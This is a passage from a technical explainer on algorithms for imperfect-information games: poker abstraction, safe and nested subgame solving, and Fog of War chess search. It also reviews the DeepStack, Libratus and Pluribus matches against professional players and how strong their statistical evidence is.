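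Potential-aware abstraction therefore compares the whole distribution of future strengths, usually by earth mover's distance. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. Turning A into B means moving all of the probability by 0.1, so the distance between them is 0.1. The distance is 0.5 between A and C and 0.4 between B and C, so the program groups A with B and keeps C apart. If it instead compared the probability of each exact future strength, all three hands would look equally different, because no two of them share a future strength.

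### Why forgetting can help

A player with perfect recall remembers which bucket the hand was in on every earlier round. Ten buckets per round give up to 10,000 sequences by the fourth round, many of which end in equally strong hands. An imperfect-recall abstraction drops the earlier buckets, so the program can use the same 10,000 buckets to distinguish current hands more finely. Ganzfried and Sandholm combined this with earth mover's distance in 2014, and Libratus later used their method.

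The proof that CFR works assumes perfect recall. Without perfect recall, small regrets in every bucket do not guarantee a small regret over the whole game. Bowling and colleagues call imperfect-recall abstractions "powerful (but unsound)". *Automated Construction of Bounded-Loss Imperfect-Recall Abstractions* cites earlier work that identified a restricted class of these abstractions for which CFR's regret in the full game stays bounded.

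### Fewer bet sizes, and what to do about the others

An action abstraction might allow only a half-pot bet, a pot-sized bet and an all-in bet. The opponent can still bet any amount, so the program needs a translation rule that maps an unlisted bet to a listed one.

An opponent can easily exploit a program that rounds bets to the nearest size. In the betting game from the first section, with $100 in the pot, the equilibrium caller calls a half-pot bet two times in three and a pot-sized bet half the time. If the program follows this strategy and rounds other bets to these two sizes, it treats a $76 bluff as a $100 bet. The bluff wins $100 or loses $76 equally often, so it earns $12 on average instead of zero. With a winning hand, the opponent can bet $74, which the program calls as often as a $50 bet. This earns about $49 on average on top of the pot, compared with $43 against a caller who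 responds correctly.

Ganzfried and Sandholm proposed a randomised rule in 2013, the pseudo-harmonic mapping. If a bet of x times the pot falls between listed sizes A and B, the program treats it as A with probability

(B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x)),

and otherwise as B. For a $75 bet into $100, this gives 3/7 for the half-pot bet and 4/7 for the pot-sized one. The program then calls with probability 3/7 × 2/3 + 4/7 × 1/2 = 4/7, which is exactly the equilibrium frequency for a bet of three quarters of the pot.

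The mapping leaves the program with the wrong pot size. After the call, the pot is $250, but the program next looks up a strategy computed for a pot of either $200 or $300. Further unlisted bets can widen the gap.

### A finer abstraction can be worse

Adding buckets or bet sizes makes an abstraction finer, but the resulting strategy can be more exploitable in the real game, as Kevin Waugh and colleagues showed in 2009 with a small poker game.

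Refining an abstraction can make the resulting strategy more exploitable, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Suppose an abstraction leaves Ann with rock and scissors and Bob with rock and paper. In equilibrium, Ann plays rock two thirds of the time and scissors one third. In the real game, the best response to this strategy wins 1/3 of a point a round. Suppose a finer abstraction gives Ann all three moves but still leaves Bob with two. Since Bob can't play scissors, paper is always at least as good for Ann as rock, and her equilibrium strategy becomes two thirds paper and one third scissors. A real opponent can play scissors, which wins 2/3 of a point a round against her. The extra move doubles Ann's exploitability because her new strategy takes advantage of a restriction that exists only in the abstract game.

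If Bob kept all his real moves, giving Ann more options could not make her equilibrium strategy more exploitable. CFR-BR, a 2012 algorithm from Bowling's group, uses this idea by restricting its own player to the abstraction and training against an opponent who plays a best response in the full game. The table compares its exploitability with that of earlier limit hold'em programs from the University of Alberta and gives each program's losses in a match against Cepheus, all in mbb/hand.

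| Program | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR (2012) | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |
| Cepheus (2014) | 1.0 | 0 |

CFR-BR used the same abstract game as Hyperborean 2011 but was about a third as exploitable, so much of the earlier program's weakness came from its training rather than its buckets. Hyperborean 2009 had a much finer abstraction than its predecessor and lost less to Cepheus, but it was 65% more exploitable. Bowling and colleagues attribute this to a technique that solved the abstraction in separate fragments, so it isn't a clean example of Waugh's effect. The comparison still shows that a program can improve in matches while becoming easier to exploit.

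### Claudico

In April and May 2015, Carnegie Mellon's no-limit program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals, Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Jason Les and Bjorn Li, at a casino in Pittsburgh. It lost about 733,000 chips with a big blind of 100, or 92 mbb/hand. The university called this a statistical tie because the margin was not significant at the 95% level, but the professionals had won by more than they usually aim for against weaker players.

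Ganzfried, one of Claudico's developers, later described hands in which translation had failed. In one, Claudico put in about half its chips before any public cards appeared and then folded an ace and a four, although calling would have been profitable. It had translated an opponent's raise to a smaller one, so it was following a strategy computed for a much smaller pot.

Claudico's buckets also caused trouble when it made very large bluffs. Against a bet of ten times the pot, the caller should call only one time in eleven, with the very best hands. The best bluffs therefore contain a card that the opponent would need for such a hand, which poker players call a blocker. *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) gives an example. With three hearts among the public cards, a player holding the ace of hearts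 and a black two has a weak hand, but knows that nobody else can have the highest flush. Grouping by equity puts this hand with weak hands that block nothing, so a program that uses such groups can't choose its bluffs properly.

### Learned and automatic grouping

A fixed set of buckets either merges two hands completely or keeps them entirely separate. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding*, give the example of the ace and nine of spades and the ace and ten of spades. On some boards with the jack and queen of spades, both hands have a pair, and any other spade would complete a flush. But only the ace and ten would make a straight flush with the king of spades, so the two hands should be played similarly but not identically.

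The Embedding CFR algorithm stores a limited number of shared strategies and gives each hand its own mixture of them, with similar hands getting similar mixtures. After each iteration, it divides each hand's regrets among the shared strategies in the same proportions as that hand's mixture. In the paper's poker experiments, this produced less exploitable strategies than several bucketing methods, including the one Libratus used, with the same memory and number of iterations. The paper's theoretical analysis of why regret falls is only approximate.

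Li and Huang's method, WEVA, still uses buckets but needs no poker knowledge to make them. It runs a few iterations of CFR without abstraction, records each hand's value at every decision, groups hands with similar values, and solves the smaller game. This works because CFR ranks hands accurately long before it finds good strategies. After ten iterations, the ranking of hands by value had a correlation above 0.996 with the ranking after 50,000, although the strategies were still highly exploitable.

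WEVA was tested on the last betting round of no-limit hold'em, where a player can hold 1,081 different hands. With 50 buckets and ten initial iterations, its exploitability was 0.28% of the pot, compared with 0.33% for equity buckets. With 200 buckets, it was slightly worse than equity buckets, at 0.20% against 0.19%, and needed 50 or more initial iterations to beat them. WEVA's advantage was much larger in a variant with two separate boards, where a hand may be strong on one and weak on the other. In that variant, with 200 buckets and ten initial iterations, its exploitability was 80% lower than with equity buckets.

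Because WEVA starts by running CFR on the unabstracted game, it can't group hands for the whole of no-limit hold'em. It also requires private information to stay fixed, which rules out mahjong, where players keep drawing tiles. Li and Huang suggest using WEVA during play instead to make new buckets for the part of the game that the players have reached.

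## How can a program search ahead when it cannot see the true position?

Subgame solving recomputes the strategy during play for only the part of the game the players have reached. That part is much smaller than the whole game, so a program can use finer buckets and more bet sizes than in its blueprint. In chess, the subgame is the current position and everything that can follow from it. In poker, it contains every pair of hands the players might hold after the same public cards and bets, because neither player knows the other's hand.

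Unlike a chess program, a poker program can't ignore the rest of the game once it has reached a subgame, because the best strategy in one subgame may depend on what the opponent could have earned in another.

### The coin game

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) demonstrates the problem with a game in which only Ann sees how a fair coin landed. She can sell the coin, which earns her 0.5 on average if it shows heads and −0.5 if it shows tails, or she can play on. If she plays on, Bob guesses the side, and Ann loses 1 if he is right and wins 1 if he is wrong.

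Heads and tails are symmetric in the guessing game itself, but outside it Ann can sell heads for more than tails. If Bob always guesses heads, Ann sells heads for 0.5 and plays on with tails for 1, an average of 0.75. If he always guesses tails, she plays on with heads for 1 and sells tails for −0.5, an average of 0.25. If he guesses heads a quarter of the time, playing on earns Ann 0.5 with heads and −0.5 with tails, the same as selling, so she averages zero. Bob can't do better, because Ann can average zero by always selling.

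More generally, if heads sells for s and tails for −s, Bob should guess heads with probability (1 − s)/2. Swapping the two prices raises that probability from 1/4 to 3/4, although the guessing game stays the same.

The simplest kind of subgame solving assumes that both players have followed the blueprint so far. Suppose the blueprint has Ann play on with three quarters of her heads and half of her tails. Bob guesses heads half the time and tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits, which gives Ann 1. Ann can average 0.5 against this deliberately poor blueprint. If she has followed it, 60% of the coins she plays on with are heads, so a program solving the subgame for Bob always guesses heads. But Ann can instead sell every heads and play on with every tails, which raises her average to 0.75. Recomputing the strategy has made Bob easier to exploit, so researchers call this method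 unsafe.

### Giving the opponent a way out

A safe method never produces a strategy more exploitable than the blueprint. In 2014, Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Michael Bowling achieved this with re-solving, which adds an imaginary choice for the opponent at the start of the subgame. The program works out that Ann would earn 0 with heads and 0.5 with tails by playing on against Bob's blueprint. In the imaginary choice, Ann can take the amount for her side of the coin or enter the subgame. The program makes no assumption about how often she plays on with each side.

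If Bob always guessed heads, Ann would enter with tails and earn 1 instead of taking 0.5. To make entering no better than opting out, Bob must guess heads at least half the time and tails at least a quarter of the time. Any strategy that meets these conditions is safe, because entering never earns Ann more than it did against the blueprint. The blueprint also meets them, so re-solving may return it unchanged, including its pointless forfeits.

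Maxmargin solving, which Moravčík and colleagues introduced in 2016, makes the smallest margin as large as possible. The margin for each side of the coin is the opt-out value minus what Ann earns by entering. Bob then guesses heads 5/8 of the time. Ann earns −0.25 with heads and 0.25 with tails, each 0.25 below the opt-out value for that side.

Bob still guards too heavily against heads, which Ann would rather sell. Brown and Sandholm's reach subgame solving accounts for what she gives up by playing on. With heads, Ann earns 0 against the blueprint if she plays on and 0.5 if she sells, so she gives up 0.5 by playing on. Bob can let her earn up to 0.5 more with heads without giving her a reason to play on, which lets him concentrate on tails. The program therefore raises the opt-out value for heads to 0.5.

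The table shows each method's result in the coin game and the highest average payoff Ann can then get. If Bob played perfectly, that payoff would be zero.

| Method | Opt-out value, heads | Opt-out value, tails | Bob guesses heads | Ann's best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | none | none | 1/2 (forfeits 1/4) | 0.5 |
| Unsafe solving | none | none | always | 0.75 |
| Re-solving | 0 | 0.5 | 1/2 to 3/4 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
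| Maxmargin | 0 | 0.5 | 5/8 | 0.375 |
| Maxmargin with gifts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Re-solving with equilibrium values | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1/4 | 0 |

A program must not use the full gift in each of two games that could follow the same choice. Suppose that after Ann plays on, a public coin toss leads to one of two identical guessing games, and that Bob's blueprint guesses each side half the time. If Bob switches to always guessing tails in one of them, Ann with heads earns 1 in that game and 0 in the other. Her average is 0.5, the same as selling. If he switches in both, she earns 1. The program therefore has to divide the gift between the two games. The gift may also be smaller than it looks, because if selling led to further play, the program would recompute its strategy there too and might reduce the value of selling. Brown and Sandholm's strongest guarantee therefore uses a lower bound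 on the gift.

### Estimated values and unexpected bets

The last row of the table uses the values Ann would get if Bob played his best possible strategy, and only the correct answer satisfies them. A program doesn't know these values in advance, but it can often estimate them well from a poor blueprint. Brown and Sandholm tested this on flop hold'em, a shortened no-limit game that ends after the betting on the first three public cards. With perfect play, the second player wins about 37 mbb/hand. They solved an abstraction 0.02% the size of the full game and used it to estimate the second player's winnings at 35 mbb/hand, even though its strategy for the first player could lose 112 mbb/hand.

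When a program uses estimates, its strategy is no longer guaranteed to be at least as good as the blueprint. Maxmargin solving still has a weaker guarantee in games where all actions are public. If every estimate is within Δ of the true value, the strategy's exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest the program could reach by changing the blueprint only in the subgames.

The next table shows exploitability in mbb/hand for the larger of the paper's two versions of flop hold'em. The blueprint sorted about 1.29 million information sets per betting sequence into buckets, and the program then solved the subgame after the flop without bucketing.

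| Method | 200 buckets | 2,000 buckets | 30,000 buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| Unsafe solving | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
| Re-solving | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 |
| Maxmargin | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 |
| Maxmargin with gifts | 134.0 | 72.2 | 18.8 |
| Estimated values, gifts and an allowance for error | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 |

Unsafe solving beat the provably safe methods in two of the three columns, but with the best blueprint it made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable. The estimate-based method did as well or better and had no such failure. Its allowance for error treats each opt-out value as uncertain, so the program doesn't give up a large gain against one hand to avoid a tiny loss against another.

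Subgame solving can also handle bets that the blueprint lacks. When the opponent makes such a bet, a program that uses nested subgame solving solves a new subgame starting from the exact bet, instead of translating it into one the blueprint includes. It does this again for each further bet the blueprint lacks. Brown and Sandholm compared the two methods in a game where one player could bet 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the pot and the other's blueprint had no 0.75 bet. The second player's exploitability was 1,465 mbb/hand with the pseudo-harmonic translation rule and 119 to 150 mbb/hand with nested solving, depending on the version. Libratus used nested solving from the third betting round onwards.

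### Stopping before the end of the game

Solving a subgame to the end is practical late in a poker hand, but not early on. A search that stops sooner needs values for the positions where it stops. In the first section's rock-paper-scissors game, where wins involving scissors count double, one value per position was not enough, because those values were based on the opponent playing the equilibrium strategy whatever the searching player did.

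Pluribus lets each player choose among several strategies for the rest of the game at the point where the search stops. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) describes the value of that point as what each player earns when they all follow their chosen strategies. Suppose Ann and Bob play rock-paper-scissors with double stakes whenever either plays scissors. Ann moves first in secret and searches one move ahead, and Bob can continue with "always rock", "always paper" or "always scissors". If Ann plays rock too often, Bob gains by choosing paper. He gains nothing by switching strategies only if Ann plays the equilibrium mixture of 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors.

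The result depends on which continuations the program includes. If Bob's only options were "always rock" and "always paper", Ann's search would have her play paper 80% of the time and scissors 20%. A real opponent could then play scissors and win an average of 1.6 points a round from her. Adding continuations helps, but the computation the search needs grows in proportion to their number.

ReBeL, the program that Brown and colleagues present in the same paper, learns its values by self-play. They explain it with a game in which each player gets one private card from a deck of 52 and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, the players cannot see their own cards. On each turn, a player announces how often they would take each action with each possible card, and a referee who can see the cards picks an action using the probabilities for the card that player holds. Everyone can then work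 out how likely each player is to hold each card. The modified game is strategically identical to the original but has no private information.

A position in the new game, called a public belief state, consists of the public events and 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold. In a two-player zero-sum game, every such state has a single value, so a neural network can learn to estimate it. In training, ReBeL solves a subgame of limited depth, using the network's estimates where the search stops. It trains the network on the values it computes for the start of the subgame, then moves to one of the belief states where the search stopped and repeats the process. DeepStack had also used such a network, but trained it on randomly generated situations, which Brown and colleagues compare to learning Go from boards with randomly placed stones.

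Brown and colleagues prove that ReBeL converges to an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game and report that it beat a top professional at heads-up no-limit hold'em by a statistically significant margin. In games without hidden information, it works much like AlphaZero. The theory assumes that both players' strategies are common knowledge. This is not true of a human opponent, and the paper gives a method for playing without that assumption.

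Student of Games, which Martin Schmid and colleagues published in 2023, uses one learning algorithm for games with and without hidden information. Its search, growing-tree CFR, solves the current game tree while expanding it, adding positions that are likely to arise or are still unexplored (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026, *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*). The search depth is not fixed in advance.

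### When common knowledge covers too much

All these methods have to account for the common-knowledge set, which contains every situation that the players cannot jointly rule out. It starts with the situations that Ann considers possible, then adds those that Bob might consider possible in any of them, then those that Ann might consider possible in any of these, and so on. In heads-up hold'em, the set never exceeds 1,326 × 1,225 deals, or about 1.6 million, and shortcuts specific to poker reduce the work much further.

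Fog of War chess, also called dark chess, has far larger common-knowledge sets. The pieces move as in ordinary chess, but players see only the squares to which their own pieces can move. There is no check, and a player wins by capturing the enemy king. A player's information set often holds up to a million positions, but it can be much larger. Zhang and Sandholm give an example in which all the pawns block each other in the middle of the board, and each side can arrange its other pieces behind them in about 2 × 10^9 ways. If neither side sees the other's pieces, each faces an information set of that size, and the common-knowledge set contains about 4 × 10^18 positions.

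Even positions that look unrelated can belong to the same set. The paper gives two positions, each after two moves by both sides, with different pieces moved. A chain of nine steps connects them, each linking two positions that one of the players can't tell apart. If the first position is the real one, everyone knows that the second is not the real one, and everyone knows that everyone knows it. Such statements remain true up to eight levels of "everyone knows" and fail at the ninth.

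Zhang and Sandholm's *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (2021) proposed ignoring such distant possibilities. Its method, knowledge-limited subgame solving, keeps only the situations the player considers possible and those the opponent might consider possible in any of them. The player's own strategy can change in the situations the player considers possible, and stays as in the blueprint everywhere else.

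The smaller search loses the safety guarantee, as the paper shows with a small game. Suppose Ann sees a random number from 1 to 100 and Bob doesn't, and then both choose heads or tails. Bob wins a point if they match and loses one if they don't. Ann's blueprint is to play heads 52% of the time whatever the number, so Bob can win at most 0.04 points a round on average.

When Ann sees the number 7, the program assumes she will still play heads 52% of the time on the other 99 numbers. Switching to tails on 7 lowers her overall frequency of heads to 51.5%, closer to even. But the program makes the same calculation for every number, so Ann always plays tails and Bob wins a full point every round. With N numbers instead of 100, the exploitability rises by a factor proportional to N.

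Zhang and Sandholm offer three ways to limit the damage. A program can use each new solution only to update the blueprint for later games, while playing the old blueprint in the current one. It can restrict the information sets where it recomputes its strategy, so that changes in one don't interfere with changes in another. Or it can recompute everywhere and accept a weaker guarantee that no equilibrium strategy can exploit the result, so an opponent can exploit it only with a strategy that is itself exploitable. In the paper's experiments on medium-sized games, the method reduced exploitability even without these precautions. A dark chess program based on it beat an amateur but lost to the world's highest-rated player, often after gaining an early advantage.

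### Obscuro

Zhang and Sandholm's 2026 paper presents a stronger Fog of War chess program, Obscuro. It keeps a list of every position consistent with its observations, which averaged about 17,000 in a 1,000-game test. For each move, it samples a few hundred of them and combines them with the tree from its previous search. It drops any position if it can deduce that the opponent knows Obscuro has ruled that position out. Unlike the 2021 program, it can then change its strategy in all the remaining positions.

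Obscuro solves this tree with Predictive CFR+ while expanding it. It uses a one-sided version of growing-tree CFR, in which only one player explores new moves at a time while the other follows its current strategy. The chess engine Stockfish 14 evaluates each new position as if both players could see the whole board. This gives the position a single value, the kind that failed in the rock-paper-scissors example, and Zhang and Sandholm suggest using continuation strategies to reduce the resulting errors. They also say that safety is hard even to define for Obscuro because it has no blueprint for the whole game.

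In matches against humans, each player had three minutes plus two seconds a move, and Obscuro ran on a desktop computer with a six-core processor. It won 97 of 100 completed games against players rated between 1450 and 2006 on chess.com. The researchers excluded another 17 games for reasons such as disconnections or opponents who clearly lost on purpose. In August 2024, Obscuro beat the top-ranked player, rated 2318, by 16 games to 4. If each side had an even chance in every game, the probability of a result at least that lopsided in either direction would be about 1.2%. The human had a night to study the first ten games before playing the other ten. Twenty fast games against one person are good evidence that Obscuro is stronger at that speed, but they are weak evidence of how it would do against someone who had studied it for months.

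Obscuro also scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the 2021 program, counting each draw as half a win. To see which changes mattered, Zhang and Sandholm played the full version, at five seconds a move, against versions that each lacked one feature.

| Feature removed | Games | Score of the full version |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's evaluation, replaced by a count of pieces and visible squares | 1,000 | 81.9% |
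| Limits on randomising | 1,000 | 70.2% |
| Freedom to change its strategy in all remaining positions | 1,000 | 58.0% |
| One-sided tree growth | 10,000 | 53.3% |
| Extra weight on positions the opponent is likely to have reached | 10,000 | 53.3% |

Obscuro limits how much it randomises, even though a predictable player would in effect let the opponent see the whole board. Its strategies are approximate and fluctuate during the search, so a move may have a small probability only by accident. It therefore chooses among at most three moves, and randomises only when its strategy appears to be worth at least as much as the program expected before the turn. With Stockfish's evaluation replaced, Obscuro still scored 55% against the 2021 program, so the better search accounts for part of its advantage. Doubling the thinking time helped less as searches became longer. Obscuro scored 56.4% with 1/8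 of a second against a version with 1/16, and 52.3% with 16 seconds against a version with 8.

### Searching by further training

Obscuro has to list every possible position, which is impossible in some larger games. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) describes a program that needs neither this list nor an explicit search tree. During play, the program keeps training its neural network by self-play from the situation it has reached. Another network generates plausible hidden situations, and a small temporary network learns when the opponent would take the imaginary opt-out used in re-solving.

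They also prove a limit on the damage when the program leaves out the opt-out but pays a penalty for moving away from its blueprint. If the penalty has strength η, the blueprint's exploitability is ε and the largest payoff is R, then the new strategy's exploitability is at most

ε + R × √(4ε/η).

The bound is loose. With R = 1, ε = 0.001 and η = 0.1, it allows an exploitability of about 0.2. The bound holds when the program applies the method to the whole game, but the overall exploitability can exceed it if the program changes its strategy only in some subgames.

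In Battleship, a program that searched this way won more than 80% of its games against the same kind of program without search, which was given equal time to train further from the start of the game. Results elsewhere were less consistent. In two small card games, re-solving made the strongest blueprints slightly more exploitable, which Kubicek and colleagues attribute to limited computing time and noise in training. In the large games, the theoretically unsafe version without the opt-out often won by more than re-solving.

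## How did programs beat professional poker players?

Between 2016 and 2019, three programs beat professionals at no-limit hold'em: DeepStack and Libratus in the two-player game, and Pluribus at tables of six. All three combine CFR with search during play. DeepStack does not store a strategy for the whole game and instead computes each decision as it arises. Libratus stores a detailed strategy for the first two betting rounds and searches in the last two. Pluribus stores a much coarser strategy, normally follows it only in the first round, and searches after that.

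### DeepStack

At each turn, DeepStack re-solves the part of the game it has reached, takes one action and discards the strategy. Moravčík and colleagues call this continual re-solving. Between turns, the program keeps only two lists. The first gives the probability of each hand it might hold, given its play so far. The second gives an upper limit on what the opponent can earn with each possible hand, which the program uses as the opt-out value in its next re-solve.

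When DeepStack acts, it uses Bayes' rule to update its list of probabilities for its own hands. Suppose it is equally likely to hold either of two hands, and it always bets the first and bets the second a quarter of the time. After it bets, the probability that it holds the first hand is 80%. DeepStack also replaces the opponent's values with those it has just computed for the position after the bet. It updates both lists again when new public cards appear.

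DeepStack does not change either list when the opponent acts. Before the opponent acts, each of their hands is worth as much as its best available action, so that value remains a valid upper limit after any action. DeepStack therefore never has to translate an unusual bet into a preset size, and its next search starts from the actual pot.

In the first two rounds, the search stops at the end of the round, and a neural network estimates what each hand is worth from there. Its inputs are the pot size, the public cards and the probabilities of each player's possible hands. Moravčík and colleagues first trained a network for positions after the fourth public card, using 10 million randomly generated situations that took over 175 core-years to solve. They then used that network to help solve a million situations after the third public card, and trained a second network on the results.

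DeepStack also considers only a few bet sizes, such as half the pot, the whole pot and all-in. Each search then covers about 10^7 decision points and takes less than five seconds on a single graphics card. The paper proves that if the network's errors are below ε and each search runs T iterations of CFR, the strategy's exploitability is below k₁ε + k₂/√T, where k₁ and k₂ depend on the game. The proof assumes that the search includes every legal bet, so it doesn't cover the version that played humans.

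The International Federation of Poker helped recruit the 33 professionals. Each had four weeks in November and December 2016 to play 3,000 hands online, at up to four tables at once, and the best three finishers won C$5,000, C$2,500 and C$1,250. Eleven players completed all their hands, one of them late. Over all 44,852 hands, DeepStack won 492 ± 220 mbb/hand in actual chips (95% margin of error). After AIVAT, a statistical correction that removes much of the effect of luck, the estimate was 486 ± 40 mbb/hand.

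The correction changed individual players' results substantially. Martin Sturc, who ranked first, won chips from DeepStack at a rate of 515 mbb/hand, but the corrected estimate puts DeepStack ahead of him by 70 ± 119 mbb/hand. DeepStack's lead over each of the other ten players who finished was statistically significant.

Moravčík and colleagues also used local best response to look for weaknesses. This program knows its opponent's strategy and picks the best immediate action, assuming that nobody will bet again. It won between 3,302 and 4,675 mbb/hand from three programs that relied on abstraction, more than four times what they would have lost by folding every hand. Against DeepStack it lost at least 350 mbb/hand in every setting. DeepStack could still have weaknesses, because the method finds only a minimum for what an opponent could win.

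### Libratus

*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes three parts of Libratus: a blueprint strategy, a subgame solver and a self-improver. In the first two betting rounds, the blueprint includes many bet sizes and treats every hand separately, and Libratus normally plays from it directly. In the last two rounds, the blueprint is much coarser, grouping 2.4 billion possible final hands into 1.25 million buckets, and Libratus uses it only to estimate what the opponent could earn with each hand.

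Libratus uses nested subgame solving without card buckets from the third round onwards, or earlier if no further betting is possible. For each hand, it also increases or decreases all its bet sizes in the subgame by a random amount of up to 8%, so that opponents keep facing new sizes.

In the first two rounds, Libratus rounded bets that were not in its blueprint to nearby sizes, which left small gaps that opponents could look for. To find these gaps, its self-improver searched each day's play for first-round bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that were far from any size in the blueprint. It computed strategies for three of these sizes overnight and added the new strategies by morning if the calculations had converged well enough.

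Brown and Sandholm tested the blueprint and nested solving against Baby Tartanian8, their program that had won the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The blueprint alone lost by 8 ± 15 mbb/hand, and the version with nested solving won by 63 ± 28, so most of the advantage came from nested solving. These tests didn't include the self-improver, so its contribution is unclear.

The match against humans, "Brains vs. Artificial Intelligence: Upping the Ante", ran for 20 days in January 2017 at the Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh. Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, all specialists in heads-up no-limit play, played 120,000 hands, 50% more than in the Claudico match. They shared $200,000. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and the remaining $120,000 depended on how much better each did than the worst of the four. Les and Kim had also played on the team that beat Claudico. Les told Campus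 Technology's *Carnegie Mellon AI Ups the Ante in 20-Day Poker Fest* (2017) that professionals had improved since then by using publicly available game-theory tools.

According to *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017), Libratus led for the first three days, but the professionals came within $50,000 after a run of wins on day six. They finished more than $1.7 million behind in virtual money, a margin of 147 mbb/hand, which is about three times what professionals aim to win. Libratus beat all four players individually. It used a supercomputer at the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center both to prepare its strategy and to play, with 100 processors running during the match.

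### Pluribus

With six players, searching to the end of a hand takes far too long at most points in the game. Brown and Sandholm (2019) estimate in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that stopping the search early reduced the computation and memory needed by at least a factor of 100,000.

Pluribus computed its blueprint in eight days on one 64-core server. This took 12,400 core-hours, which would have cost about $144 at 2019 cloud prices. After the first betting round, the blueprint sorts hands into only 200 buckets per round. During most of the training, Pluribus skipped actions with very large negative regrets in 95% of iterations. This saved time and made the buckets more accurate, because hands that a good player would already have folded no longer had much influence on the strategy they shared with the rest of their bucket.

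In the first betting round, Pluribus follows its blueprint and searches only if an opponent makes an unusual bet and no more than four players remain. In later rounds it always searches. It assigns each player a probability for every possible hand and updates these on the assumption that everyone follows its own computed strategy. It then computes a strategy for every hand it could hold and follows the one for its actual hand.

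Where the search stops, each remaining player chooses among four continuation strategies. One is the blueprint. Each of the other three multiplies the blueprint's probability of one action (folding, calling or raising) by five, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. If the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 60% and raises 20%, the version biased towards folding folds 56% of the time, calls 33% and raises 11%. In an earlier two-player program, only the opponent could choose among continuations, which made the searching player too cautious.

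Pluribus ran on two processors with no graphics cards. Playing against copies of itself, it averaged 20 seconds per hand, about twice as fast as professionals usually play.

The first experiment put one copy of Pluribus at a table with five humans, drawn from 13 professionals who included all four who had played Libratus. They played 10,000 hands over 12 days. The humans knew which player was Pluribus. They played under aliases, so they could track how each opponent played but didn't know which human was behind which alias. Brown and Sandholm told them not to collude. Players earned between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand, depending on their luck-adjusted results. Pluribus won 48 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 25.

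In the second experiment, one human faced five copies of Pluribus. The copies had no information about who their opponents were, so they couldn't deliberately work together against the human. Darren Elias, who according to Carnegie Mellon University held the record for World Poker Tour titles, and Chris Ferguson, a six-time World Series of Poker winner, each played 5,000 hands. Each received $2,000 and could earn another $2,000 by doing better than the other. To reduce the effect of luck further, the researchers replayed every hand with a copy of Pluribus in the human's seat and compared the results. The humans lost an average of 33 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 15. Elias lost 40 and Ferguson 25. Brown and Sandholm suggest that Ferguson may have lost less because of luck, skill or his habit of folding in unfamiliar, difficult situations.

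### How the programs played

Professionals who played Pluribus remarked on its unusual bet sizes and on how consistently it mixed its actions. The bet sizes are unusual because Pluribus calculates them without learning from human games. Its mixing is consistent because it picks each action at random from the probabilities it has computed, whereas a human who wants to bluff a third of the time has to randomise without falling into a pattern.

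Pluribus also departed from some conventional advice. Many players consider it a mistake to "donk bet", which means opening a round with a bet after ending the previous one with a call, but Pluribus did this far more often than professionals. Like them, it generally avoided "limping", or entering a hand by calling the big blind instead of raising. It tried limping early in training and gradually stopped, except from the small blind, where the player has already put in half the amount needed to call.

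### Are the results convincing?

The table summarises the four matches, with margins at 95% confidence. The margins for Pluribus are calculated from its standard errors, and the margin for Libratus is estimated from the p-value of 0.0002 that Brown and Sandholm report.

| Match | Hands | Program's win rate (mbb/hand) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack against 33 professionals | 44,852 | 486 | ±40 |
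| Libratus against four specialists | 120,000 | 147 | about ±80 |
| One Pluribus against five humans | 10,000 | 48 | ±49 |
| Five copies of Pluribus against one human | 10,000 | 33 | ±29 |

The margin of error for Libratus's win rate is based on the assumption that the hands were independent. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that both sides adapted during the match, and they give the significance figures mainly as a guide to how much luck the game involves. Even so, Libratus's lead of 147 mbb/hand is nearly twice the margin of error.

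The evidence from Pluribus's match against five humans is weaker. Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.028 from a one-tailed test, which considers only whether Pluribus was better. A two-tailed test, which also considers whether it was worse, gives about 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Brown and Sandholm also left 13 extra hands out of the analysis. Including them would have raised Pluribus's win rate from 47.7 to 50.9 mbb/hand, because it gained about 33 big blinds in those hands, even after the correction for luck. The second experiment is more convincing, and combining the two gives a two-tailed p-value of about 0.004. Neither experiment can show that Pluribus is better than any particular professional. Five of the 13 humans had higher estimated win rates than Pluribus, but the estimates for individual players are imprecise, with standard errors ranging from 86 to 515 mbb/hand.

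DeepStack's margin is by far the largest, but its opponents were much weaker. The 22 players who didn't finish lost about 740 mbb/hand on average, almost what they would have lost by folding every hand. Two of the finishers lost about 1,000. Only the top three won prizes, so players who were far behind had little reason to continue or concentrate. The six best finishers lost between 70 and 212 mbb/hand, which is closer to what the specialists lost to Libratus, although selecting the best results understates DeepStack's advantage.

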